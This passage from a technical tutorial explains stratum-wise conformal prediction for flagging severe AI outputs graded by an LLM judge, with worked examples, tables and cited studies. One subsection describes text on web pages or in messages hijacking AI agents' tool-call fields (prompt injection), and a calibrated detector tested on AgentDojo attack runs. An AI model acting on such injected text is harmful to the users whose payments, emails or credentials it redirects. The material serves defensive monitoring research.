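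With the pooled threshold of 1.8, the interval would contain only 2, 3 and 4, and nobody would read the output. Now it also contains 5 and 7. Grade 7 is 4 points from the judge's grade, and the judge was wrong by that much on enough severe calibration outputs that the developer cannot rule that grade out.

### Why the guarantee holds in every stratum

If the calibration outputs and the new output are exchangeable, then for every stratum S that has positive probability,

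P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y ∈ S) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof depends on only one candidate, the panel's true grade. Step 4 compares that candidate's score with the threshold for its stratum, which is the output's true stratum. The interval therefore contains the true grade exactly when the output's true score does not exceed that threshold. The other candidates affect the interval's width but not its coverage.

Suppose the panel had graded all n + 1 outputs, and fix which of them lie in S. Suppose these are the new output and m calibration outputs. Because all n + 1 outputs are exchangeable, reordering these m + 1 outputs doesn't change their joint distribution, and it doesn't change which positions hold outputs from S. Their scores are therefore exchangeable too, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. By the same argument as for the pooled method, the chance that the new score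 is at most q_S is at least 1 − α. This holds for every m and every set of positions, so it also holds on average. For the severe stratum in the example, the chance is 46/51, or 90.2%, if there are no ties.

Marginal coverage is also at least 90%, because it averages the coverage of the strata. When an interval contains a panel grade of 7 or more, it reaches the severe range and the developer flags the output. The developer therefore flags at least 90% of severe outputs on average, however rare they are. Neither the pooled method nor grouping by the judge's grade could ensure this.

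### Gaps in the interval

The interval in the example contains 5 and 7 but not 6. Grade 6 is closer to the judge's grade than 7 is, but the interval excludes it because the judge is more accurate on serious outputs, where an error of 3 points is unusual, than on severe ones, where even an error of 4 points is not. With these thresholds, the interval includes grade 6 when the judge's grade is at least 3.2 and grade 7 when it is at least 2.5, so every output the judge grades between those two values has the same gap.

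A gap in the interval is awkward to explain to a reviewer, so the developer can fill it by including every grade between the lowest and the highest. Filling only adds grades, so the guarantee still holds, but coverage can rise above the target. In the example, the extra coverage goes to outputs the panel grades 6. Filling does not change which outputs people read, because the highest grade in the interval stays the same.

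With categories, the prediction set is empty when no label passes its own threshold. Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual case and send the case to a human reviewer.

### A simulation and a study of conflict deaths

Randahl and colleagues first tested their method on simulated data. Each case had two features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an outcome whose logarithm was normally distributed around the sum of the features, with a standard deviation of 0.5. This produces many low outcomes and a few very high ones. They fitted a linear regression to the logarithm of the outcome on 5,000 cases, calibrated on 2,500 and tested on another 2,500. The nonconformity score was the absolute error on the original scale, and the target coverage was 90%. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table shows coverage in each quarter of the true outcomes.

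| Intervals | Overall | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 90% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 64% |
| Two ranges | 90% | 89% | 91% | 100% | 80% |
| Four ranges, gaps left | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four ranges, gaps filled | 91% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Six ranges, gaps left | 90% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Six ranges, gaps filled | 92% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
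| Log-normal model | 90% | 82% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

The standard intervals covered only 64% of the top quarter. Calibrating each quarter separately raised this to 90%, while calibrating two ranges separately raised it only to 80%. The upper range still had 90% coverage overall, because coverage in the third quarter was 100%.

The most surprising result is in the log-normal row, where the intervals missed 18% of the top quarter. These intervals come from the type of distribution that generated the data, so they should cover close to 90% of outcomes for every combination of features. But a case can land in the top quarter because its features predict a high outcome or because chance raised the outcome, and the intervals miss the cases where chance raised it most. Even a judge that assigned the exact probability to every grade would therefore not automatically provide stratum coverage.

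Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that demanding high coverage for every rare kind of outcome conflicts with the usual aim of returning only plausible values. If grades scatter around the prediction with normal noise of standard deviation 1, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 covers 95% of grades for every output, but it covers none of the grades that fall further away than that. Requiring high coverage only in a few strata fixed in advance is a much weaker demand, but it still conflicts with that aim. The example's interval includes grade 7 because leaving it out at that judge's grade would miss too many severe outputs, even though most outputs with that judge's grade are harmless.

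Randahl and colleagues then used real data from the Violence Early-Warning System, a project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. The outcome was each country's monthly number of deaths in conflicts involving a state, from 2000 to 2022. About 86.7% of these country-months had no deaths, while the worst 1% accounted for nearly 75% of all deaths. A random forest with 64 features, some based on the topics of news articles, predicted the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths. The researchers then converted the intervals back to whole numbers of deaths.

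They compared three ways of dividing the scale. One separated only zero from non-zero months. The finest had seven ranges: 0, 1–2, 3–7, 8–20, 21–54, 55–148, and 149 or more deaths. The third merged neighbouring non-zero ranges in pairs, leaving four ranges including zero. In each of 1,000 runs, they randomly assigned 70% of the country-months to training, 20% to calibration and 10% to testing, again with a 90% target.

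| Intervals | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Two ranges | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Four ranges | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Seven ranges | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Quantile regression | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Negative binomial model | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Poisson model | 90% | 99% | 32% |

Months with deaths make up 13.3% of the data, so by the dilution bound, coverage among them could have fallen as low as 25% at a 90% target. The standard intervals covered 52% of them. Separate calibration raised coverage to the target, and it stayed near 90% in each range that had its own threshold. Quantile regression came close to the target without strata, but covered only 80% of the months with 149 or more deaths.

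The bin-conditional intervals are wider than standard conformal intervals, and their width grows with the number of ranges. Randahl and colleagues call the increase slight, but they plot the widths instead of listing them. The plot for conflict deaths has a logarithmic axis marked from 1 to 8,000 deaths, on which even a doubling would look small.

The random splits also make the test easier than real forecasting. Consecutive months of the same war can appear in the training, calibration and test data, and shuffling makes the three sets exchangeable by construction. Randahl and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability is a strong assumption here and unlikely to hold fully in practice. They also tried a single split by date and report nearly correct coverage, with slight undercoverage in the tails, but they publish no figures. One such split is weak evidence that the method works when conflicts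 change over time.

Coverage of the highest outcomes in the simulated data also remained far below 90%, even with six ranges. The top range has a single threshold, so its misses can fall mostly on its most extreme cases, just as the pooled method's misses fall on the top quarter. In the running example, four of the 50 severe calibration scores may lie above the severe threshold. If only four outputs have grade 10, the intervals could miss all of them.

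### How many harmless outputs people have to read

The main drawback of stratum coverage is that intervals for harmless outputs can reach the severe range. With the absolute difference as the score, an interval reaches that range whenever the judge's grade is at least 7 minus the severe threshold. With a severe threshold of 4.5, the developer flags every output the judge grades 2.5 or higher, compared with 5.2 or higher under the pooled threshold.

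Suppose the developer applies both rules to another 10,000 outputs with the same mix of grades. The last row of the table is for a second judge, which grades harmless outputs the same way as the first but is worse on severe ones, so its severe threshold is 6. All counts are invented.

| Rule | Flagged if the judge gives | Minor | Serious | Severe | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold of 1.8 | 5.2 or more | 20 | 90 | 10 | 120 |
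| Severe threshold of 4.5 | 2.5 or more | 1,140 | 413 | 47 | 1,600 |
| Severe threshold of 6, worse judge | 1 or more | 5,705 | 447 | 48 | 6,200 |

With stratum calibration, people find 47 of the 50 severe outputs instead of 10, but they have to read 1,600 outputs instead of 120. At five minutes per output, this takes about 133 hours instead of 10. They read 40 more outputs for each additional severe one they find, and only 2.9% of the flagged outputs are severe. With the worse judge, people read 62% of all outputs. If the severe threshold were 7, they would have to read every output.

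Most of this review load comes from the judge, not the calibration. Any cut-off on the judge's grade that caught 47 of the severe outputs would flag roughly the same harmless ones. The pooled method requires less review only because it catches fewer severe outputs, leaving 40 unread. To reduce the load at the same coverage, the developer needs a judge that better separates severe from harmless outputs, or a nonconformity score that uses more information than the judge's grade.

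A simpler score can also help when flagging is all that matters. If the panel grades an output 10, the judge grades it 5, and the interval ends at 9, the output counts as a miss even though the developer flags it and someone reads it. The developer can instead give every severe candidate grade the same score, 7 minus the judge's grade. The interval then contains either all the severe grades or none of them, so covering a severe output is the same as flagging it. Errors within the severe range no longer raise the threshold.

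On their 15 datasets, Singh and colleagues also tried a more cautious version of separate thresholds for each class, designed to reduce the harm from wrong decisions. It raised minority coverage from 92.2% to 97.7% but nearly doubled the share of cases sent to a reviewer, to 71.9%. Two refined nonconformity scores used with a pooled threshold covered only 55.6% and 48.7% of minority cases, so a better score alone did not make up for pooling.

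### Accepting less than full stratum coverage

If the review load is too high, the developer can choose thresholds between the pooled one and the separate ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) introduces two ways to do this for identifying plants and animals from photographs, where there can be thousands of species and some have hardly any calibration images.

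Their simpler method takes a weighted average of the two thresholds. With equal weights, the severe threshold in the example becomes (4.5 + 1.8)/2 = 3.15, and flagging starts at a judge's grade of 3.85. Marginal coverage is guaranteed only at 1 − 2α, or 80%, because a score above the average of two thresholds must be above at least one of them, and each of these events has a probability of at most α. In their experiments, marginal coverage stayed close to 1 − α. However, the severe stratum no longer has its own guarantee.

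Ding and colleagues' other method targets macro-coverage, the plain average of coverage across classes. They show that, for a given average set size, the sets with the highest macro-coverage include a class when its probability for a given output, divided by its overall frequency, is high enough. Suppose an output has a 3% chance of being severe and a 90% chance of being minor. If 0.5% of all outputs are severe and 95% are minor, the ratios are 6 and 0.95, so the severe class enters the set first. Users can also give some classes more weight than others.

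The method of Ding and colleagues still guarantees only marginal coverage. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) introduces a weighted form of conformal prediction that guarantees macro-coverage. The protection this gives any single stratum depends on the number of strata. With three strata and 90% macro-coverage, coverage in the severe stratum must be at least 70%, because anything lower would pull the average below 90% even if coverage in the other two were perfect. With ten or more strata, coverage in any one of them could be zero while macro-coverage remained at 90%.

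### Where to cut the strata

The guarantee holds for any cut points, so the developer can place them where decisions change. If grade 7 triggers escalation, a stratum should start at 7. Randahl and colleagues also argue that the choice should depend mainly on which ranges the user cares about, and describe their own seven ranges as essentially arbitrary.

Strata that are too broad bring back the original problem. If the developer merges serious and severe outputs into one stratum of 500, the threshold is at rank 451. That means 49 scores can lie above it, and these could belong to 49 of the 50 severe outputs.

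Strata that are too narrow contain few scores, which tends to make the thresholds erratic and the intervals wide. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) gives an example with only 87 calibration cases in four bins. Over 50 random splits, 26% of the bins were so small that their threshold was the largest score in the bin. Using more strata also creates more places where a coverage gap can appear.

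The developer has to fix the cuts before seeing the calibration scores. Suppose the developer sees that the five largest errors on severe outputs all occurred at grade 7 and decides to start the severe stratum at 8. The threshold for that stratum falls, partly because the judge may be more accurate at higher grades and partly because the developer has removed scores that were large by chance. A new output with grade 8 has not gone through this selection, so its score is more likely to rank high among the remaining ones, and coverage can drop below 90%.

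Angelopoulos and colleagues allow cuts chosen from the data used to train the predictor, since these data are separate from the calibration set. Randahl and colleagues suggest that users could optimise the cuts by cross-validation, which should also use data outside the calibration set. In their simulation, they departed slightly from this rule by cutting at the quartiles of the calibration outcomes. With about 625 cases in each of the four ranges, the quartiles barely vary from one calibration set to the next, and coverage stayed at 90%.

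### Strata that overlap or depend on the input

Stratum coverage is an average over all severe outputs, so it can hide differences between kinds of severe output. In the earlier example, 20 of the severe outputs were chat replies and 30 were agent actions. If the intervals missed five chat replies and no agent actions, they would cover 90% of the severe outputs but only 75% of the chat replies.

One solution is to calibrate severe chat replies and severe agent actions separately with Mondrian conformal prediction, but its groups cannot overlap, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups to overlap. It builds on the quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues, in which an output's threshold is the sum of one adjustment for each group it belongs to. In the Kandinsky version, group membership can depend on the candidate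 grade as well as the output's features.

Suppose the developer wants coverage in five groups: all outputs, outputs graded 4 or higher, outputs graded 7 or higher, agent actions, and agent actions graded 7 or higher. When the developer tests grade 8 for an agent action, the threshold is the sum of all five adjustments. When the developer tests grade 2 for the same action, the threshold includes only the adjustments for all outputs and for agent actions. A single regression on the calibration set gives all five adjustments, and the developer can reuse them for every new output. If the groups do not overlap, the result is nearly the same as calibrating each group separately.

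The drawback is a weaker guarantee for rare groups. For independent draws, Bairaktari and colleagues prove a bound on how far coverage in each group can be from the target. The bound holds with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set, and it is inversely proportional to the group's share of all outputs. With 10,000 calibration outputs and a probability of 95%, one term of the bound is already 13 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of outputs. For the severe stratum, which makes up 0.5%, that term is 533 points. The bound is therefore uninformative for severe outputs, because coverage can't be more than 100 points from the target.

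They also give a slower version that repeats the regression for every candidate grade of every new output. On average over calibration sets, its coverage in a group differs from the target by at most d/((n + 1)p), where d is the number of groups and p is the group's share. With five groups, this limit is 10 percentage points for the severe stratum, so coverage could be as low as 80%. Separate calibration guarantees at least 90% there, so it is the better choice when the strata do not overlap.

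Bairaktari and colleagues tested the faster version on online comments, where a language model predicted whether each comment was toxic. They combined eight demographic attributes mentioned in the comments with the two true labels to form 16 overlapping groups, so one group could be toxic comments that mention a given religion. They averaged the distance from the target over all groups and repeated the test 100 times with reshuffled data. The Kandinsky method had the smallest average distance when groups averaged more than 500 calibration comments. With 250 per group, ordinary calibration by true label did better, but it did not improve with more data because it ignored the demographic attributes.

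The method can also handle groups whose members the developer cannot identify with certainty. In a second test, Bairaktari and colleagues predicted people's incomes and wanted equal coverage in up to 31 US states, but hid each person's state at test time. They estimated the probability that a person lived in each state and used these probabilities as partial memberships. With 4,000 calibration cases per state, this gave more even coverage than the methods they compared it with. A developer could treat users' ages the same way, for example to seek coverage among severe replies to children when most users' ages are unknown. But with only 50 severe outputs in the calibration set, the regression would have far less data per group than in either test.

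## How many severe outputs calibration and checking need

In the running example, the severe threshold comes from 50 outputs, and the panel had to grade 10,000 to find them. The proof of the guarantee works for any number of calibration outputs, but with very few severe outputs the threshold is infinite, and with a few dozen it varies so much by chance that real coverage can fall well below the target. The developer also needs more severe outputs, kept out of calibration, to check the result.

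### The lowest possible miscoverage level

The threshold for a stratum with n calibration outputs is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. That score exists only if the rank is at most n, which requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, that is, α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

With 50 severe outputs, this floor is 1/51, or about 2%. A 90% target uses the 46th smallest score, and a 95% target uses the 49th. A 99% target would need the 51st, but there are only 50, so every interval would include all the grades from 7 to 10 and people would have to read every output.

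No choice of threshold among the 50 scores can lower this floor. If there are no ties, the new severe output has the largest of all 51 scores with probability 1/51, and then even the largest calibration score is too low a threshold. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 1/51 requires an assumption about errors larger than any the developer has observed.

With 9 to 18 severe outputs, the 90% threshold is finite, but it is the largest score in the stratum, so a single bad mistake by the judge determines how many outputs people read.

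### The coverage that one calibration set delivers

Like the marginal guarantee, the stratum guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this average describes practice only if users recalibrate on fresh data before each round of predictions. Most users calibrate once and keep the threshold, so they need to know the coverage that this one threshold gives.

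For independent outputs and continuous scores, the distribution of that coverage is known exactly. Let t be the 85th percentile of scores across all severe outputs. Coverage is less than 85% when the threshold is below t. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, so this happens when at least 46 of them are below t. Each score is below t with probability 0.85, so the binomial distribution gives an 11% probability that coverage is less than 85%.

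Repeating the calculation for every level of coverage shows that coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is the rank. Here the distribution is Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. About 43% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and 2% give less than 80%.

Kladny and colleagues observed this spread when classifying microscope images into nine types of tissue, with a 90% coverage target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 20% that the beta distribution predicts. With 200 images, almost none did.

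The spread shrinks slowly as data accumulate. In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) shows that with n calibration examples and a target of 1 − α, coverage typically differs from the target by about √(α(1 − α)/n), and that no method can improve on this rate. To reduce the standard deviation to 1 percentage point at a 90% target, the developer would need about 900 severe outputs. If 0.5% of outputs are severe, the developer would have to grade about 180,000 outputs to find that many.

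### Choosing a stricter rank

A developer who wants more than coverage on average can choose a higher rank. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a guarantee of this kind for engineering models, where data can be scarce for some regions of an aircraft. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a similar rule. The developer picks δ, the highest acceptable probability that the calibration set gives less than the target coverage, then takes the lowest rank that keeps this probability at or below δ. The table shows the options with 50 severe outputs and a 90% target.

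| Rank | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 90.2% | 43% |
| 47 | 92.2% | 25% |
| 48 | 94.1% | 11% |
| 49 | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 0.5% |

To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the developer needs to use the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th. If the 46th is 4.5 and the 49th is 6, people have to read about 6,200 of every 10,000 outputs instead of 1,600.

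In a large stratum, the extra confidence requires only a slightly higher rank. For the 9,500 minor outputs, the rank rises from 8,551 to about 8,600, which corresponds to an ordinary target of 90.5%.

The stricter guarantee also has a higher minimum n, which is 29. Even the largest score has probability 0.9ⁿ of giving less than 90% coverage, and for smaller n this probability is above 5%. The last column assumes that 0.5% of outputs are severe and that the panel grades a random sample.

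| Target coverage | Severe outputs needed for a finite threshold | Severe outputs needed for 95% confidence | Outputs to grade for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 5,800 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 59,800 |

Computing these figures from the exact distribution is better than using general inequalities. For a threshold at rank 45 of 50, Vovk's simple bound guarantees only 73% coverage at 95% confidence, while the exact beta distribution gives 80%.

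### Checking coverage on new severe outputs

All of these calculations assume that the calibration outputs resemble the new ones. To find out whether the intervals work in practice, the developer has to test them on severe outputs that were not used for calibration.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that measured coverage then varies by chance with both the calibration set, which determines the true coverage, and the test set, on which coverage is measured. With 50 severe outputs in each set, measured coverage has a standard deviation of 5.9 points, compared with 4.1 for true coverage.

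If the prediction intervals cover 45 of 50 severe test outputs, the exact 95% confidence interval for their true coverage runs from about 78% to 97%. The prediction intervals may therefore miss anywhere from about one in thirty severe outputs to about one in five.

Showing at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 29 severe outputs, with no misses. If coverage were only 90%, the intervals would cover all 29 less than 5% of the time. Showing 95% coverage takes 59 outputs and 99% takes 299, also with no misses. These numbers match those in the table because the calculation is the same. If the developer decides in advance to allow one miss, the 90% test needs 46 outputs, and allowing two raises that to 61.

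Intervals with a true coverage of 95% often fail such a small test, because they have only a 23% chance of covering all 29 outputs. The developer needs about 200 severe test outputs for an 80% chance of showing that the coverage of these intervals is at least 90%.

Splitting the original 50 doesn't help much. If the developer calibrates on 21 at a 90% target and tests on the other 29, the chance of no misses is about 17%.

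The test sample must also include outputs that the intervals did not flag. If the panel grades only flagged outputs, it will miss the severe ones that were not flagged, and measured coverage will be higher than actual coverage.

### Finding out where the intervals miss

A single coverage figure doesn't show which kinds of output the intervals miss. Evaluators usually divide the test data into groups and compare their coverage, but this needs many cases per group and can overlook a problem spread across several groups. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier instead.

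A classifier can test for uneven coverage by learning to predict, from an output's features, whether the output's interval contains the true value. If coverage is 90% for every combination of features, no classifier can do better than always answering "90%". A classifier that does better on data it was not trained on is therefore evidence of uneven coverage. With a suitable measure of error, the size of its advantage estimates the average distance between coverage and the target. A weak classifier tends to underestimate that distance.

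Braun and colleagues tested this on simulated data with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcome was. They compared constant-width intervals, whose coverage was on average 9.8 points away from the 90% target, with ideal intervals that had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. On 1,500 test cases, the classifier method estimated this distance at 9.1 points for the constant intervals and about zero for the ideal ones. A measure based on clusters of similar cases gave nearly equal estimates for the two, 1.6 and 1.4 points. A search for the worst-covered region estimated coverage there at 74% for the constant intervals and 79% for the ideal ones, although the ideal intervals' true coverage was 90%.

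This method could help a developer find, for example, that the intervals miss more often on long agent transcripts. But it can't replace a test on severe outputs, because the classifier uses only features known before grading. If the judge mistakes a severe output for a harmless one, the classifier may do the same. The developer could train the classifier on severe test outputs alone, but 50 outputs with five misses would be very little training data.

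Braun and colleagues warn against grouping test cases by their true outcome, because even ideal intervals can miss all of the most extreme outcomes. But when the outcome is severity, those misses are the failures the developer is looking for.

### Sharing data between strata

If a stratum has too few outputs for its own threshold, the developer can pool it with other strata. The pooled threshold is more stable, but the coverage guarantee then applies to the pool as a whole, not to each stratum in it.

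*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes clustered conformal prediction, which combines classes whose nonconformity scores have similar distributions. The method uses part of the calibration data to compute several quantiles of each class's scores and groups classes with similar quantiles. It then calculates one threshold per cluster from the remaining data. Classes with too few cases to cluster get the pooled threshold.

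They tested it on four image datasets. The table shows the results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using a 90% coverage target and one of their three nonconformity scores. Each cell gives the average distance of a class's coverage from the target, in percentage points, followed by the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Calibration images per class, on average | One pooled threshold | Threshold per class | Threshold per cluster |
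|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 7.7; 354 labels | 4.9; 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 5.4; 23 labels | 3.9; 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 labels | 3.4; 5.1 labels | 3.1; 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 labels | 2.8; 4.2 labels | 2.8; 2.7 labels |

The 354 labels mostly result from the floor. With an average of 10 images per class, roughly a third of the classes have fewer than nine by chance. These classes have infinite thresholds, so they appear in every prediction set.

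The 90% coverage guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole. For a single class it drops to 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the cluster. Suppose a developer puts serious and severe outputs in one cluster, and the judge is within 2.8 points on 90% of serious outputs but only 60% of severe ones. Then ε is at least 0.3, and the guarantee for severe outputs is at most 60%. Clustering works when rare classes resemble other classes, but severe outputs matter here because the judge's errors on them are different.

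Clustering might work better for kinds of harm within the severe stratum, such as fraud and self-harm, if the judge makes similar errors on several of them. But if the 50 severe outputs fall into ten kinds with five each, every kind has too few for clustering, and the developer has to use one threshold for all severe outputs. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend clustering at around 20 to 75 cases per class, and consider separate thresholds a good choice once the rarest class has about 100.

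The frequency-adjusted score and the averaged thresholds of Ding, Fermanian and Salmon give a weaker guarantee, of marginal coverage only. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon tested both on photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a coverage target of 90%. A pooled threshold gave sets of 1.6 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. With a separate threshold for each species, none had coverage that low, but the average set contained 780 species. The frequency-adjusted score reduced the number of species with coverage of 50% or less to 180, with an average set of 2.6 species.

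Averaging the thresholds, with 99% of the weight on the separate ones and 1% on the pooled one, shrank the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The classifier gives most rare species a probability close to zero, so even a slightly lower threshold excludes them from most sets. The counts of poorly covered species are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than 10 test images. Results were similar, though, on a reduced dataset with 100 test images per species.

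### Tool calls by AI agents

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety application that encountered the floor. AI agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with fields such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment. Text that an agent reads on a web page or in a message can change these fields against the user's wishes. A detector scores each field for signs of such influence, and the system allows the field if its score is below a threshold.

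They set a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as target (where an action is directed), credential, command or content. For each role, they limit the share of fields that outside text has altered and the system still allows. They choose the highest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays within a budget, where k is the number of such fields in the calibration data. Even when k is zero, this ratio is 1/(n + 1), the same floor as for prediction intervals.

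The experiment used recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and split the data at random 20 times. The target role had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, so the floor was between 0.2% and 0.7%. A budget of 1% was therefore possible, and the measured rates were 0.0% to 0.3%.

The credential role had only 0 to 22 calibration fields. Its average floor ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no credential fields in some splits. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which lowered the floor to between 0.14% and 0.49%. They did not observe the system allowing any altered credentials.

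The 1% guarantee, however, holds only for the pooled group. If credentials made up 5% of that group, their rate could be as high as 20% under the dilution bound. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe credentials as controlled in their tests but not individually certified. They would need about 300 credential fields to certify a 1% rate at 95% confidence, but all six models together supplied about 91. If the fields are independent, that number is enough to certify a rate of at most about 3%.

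They also show how to make a guarantee hold for several groups at once by dividing the acceptable probability of failure among them. If the developer in the running example wants 95% confidence that all three strata have at least 90% coverage, each stratum can have a failure probability of at most a third of 5%, or about 1.7%. Using the score at rank 49 as the severe threshold exceeds that limit, so the threshold has to be the largest of the 50 scores.

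The system that achieved the low rates in the tool-call study also blocked or changed 31% of the harmless fields. The agents completed 35% of their tasks without any defence, 25% when the system restored altered fields to trusted values, and 10% when it rejected the flagged calls.

### A survey with thin groups

Separate thresholds worked well for Texas drivers, where even the smallest group had more than 8,000 calibration records. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, tried them on groups with only 32 to 355 calibration cases. They divided the 4,591 US adults in a Pew survey into 12 groups by race and education, and predicted, on a five-point scale, how respondents expected AI to affect the country or their lives. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the test on 100 random splits.

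With Rafe and Das's best model, one pooled threshold left an average gap of 13.5 points between the best- and worst-covered groups. Separate thresholds for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points and increased the average prediction set from 3.24 to 3.28 answers. The changes were largest in small groups. Among Black college graduates, who had 45 calibration cases, the average set grew by 0.44 answers. They conclude that calibrating each group separately does not reliably fix the problem when groups are this small.

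The gap is a poor measure of the benefit, though, because some test groups had only about 30 people and their measured coverage varies a lot by chance. By a rough calculation, groups of these sizes would show a gap of about 12 points even if every group had exactly 90% coverage. Without survey weights, the gap under the pooled threshold was 11.5 points, so it may be mostly noise. Averaged over the 100 splits, group coverage under the pooled threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. Coverage was lowest for Black college graduates. Separate thresholds helped this group, raising its coverage to 92.5%, but produced larger sets.

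Rafe and Das also tried moving each group's threshold towards the pooled one. They gave the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), so small groups rely more on the pooled data. This gave a gap of 13.3 points and an average set of 3.25 answers, almost the same as pooling. For the 50 severe outputs in the running example, the weight would be one half, as in the earlier example of averaged thresholds.

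## Severity beyond anything observed

With 50 severe outputs in the calibration set, a developer cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51 without assuming something about errors larger than any observed. The developer may still need 99.9% coverage, or want to know about harm worse than anything the panel has graded.

Three methods rely on such assumptions but predict different things. Extreme conformal prediction extrapolates the threshold of a prediction interval. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities estimate how risky the riskiest queries in a whole deployment will be. Bounds on the time to an unsafe output predict how many answers a model can probably give to one prompt before it gives an unsafe one.

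### Extrapolating the threshold

Split conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 calibration outputs to target 99.99% coverage. Pasche and colleagues instead fit a curve to the largest nonconformity scores and use it to set a threshold above the highest observed score.

The curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, for most familiar distributions the amounts by which values exceed a high cut-off u approximately follow it, and the approximation improves as u rises. If S is the score of a new output, then for any s above u,

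P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far scores typically extend past u. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large scores become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and scores many times larger than u remain possible. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, so raising the score by a fixed amount always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor. If ξ is negative, no score can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

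Suppose k of the n calibration scores lie above u. Solving for the score that a new output exceeds with probability α gives

q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(k/(nα))^ξ − 1].

The developer estimates σ and ξ from only the k largest scores. The estimates are noisy if k is small, but raising k too far brings in ordinary scores that the approximation does not describe.

Suppose AI agents make purchases for users. Severity is the money a user loses, and the score is that loss minus the judge's prediction of it. Of 1,000 calibration scores, 50 exceed $200, and the fitted scale is $80. For a 99.99% target, k/(nα) is 0.05/0.0001 = 500. With a shape of 0.2, the threshold is 200 + 400 × (500^0.2 − 1), or about $1,186. The table shows how much the threshold depends on the shape.

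| Shape ξ | Threshold for 99.99% |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | $485 |
| 0 | $697 |
| 0.2 | $1,186 |
| 0.4 | $2,402 |

The standard error of the shape is about 0.17 by the usual large-sample formula, (1 + ξ)/√k. Shapes of 0 and 0.4 are both little more than one standard error from the estimate, yet the thresholds they imply differ by a factor of more than three.

### Allowing for error in the fit

Pasche and colleagues guard against this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead of the estimate itself. They choose two error levels so that

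(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α,

and take the upper end U of a (1 − α₂) confidence interval for the (1 − α₁) quantile of the scores. With probability at least 1 − α₂, U is no lower than the true quantile. A new score is at or below the true quantile with probability at least 1 − α₁. If the new output is independent of the calibration set, both happen with at least the product of these probabilities, and the interval then contains the true severity. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this argument.

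A simple choice is to set both error levels to α/2. In the example, the developer would then need a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile. The estimate of that quantile is $1,392, but an interval at such high confidence must allow for much heavier tails. With a shape of 0.6 and the same scale, the quantile would be about $8,500.

The coverage guarantee holds only if the confidence interval has its nominal coverage, which depends on the generalized Pareto approximation. The supporting theory is asymptotic and requires both the calibration set and k to grow, with k becoming a smaller share of the set. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

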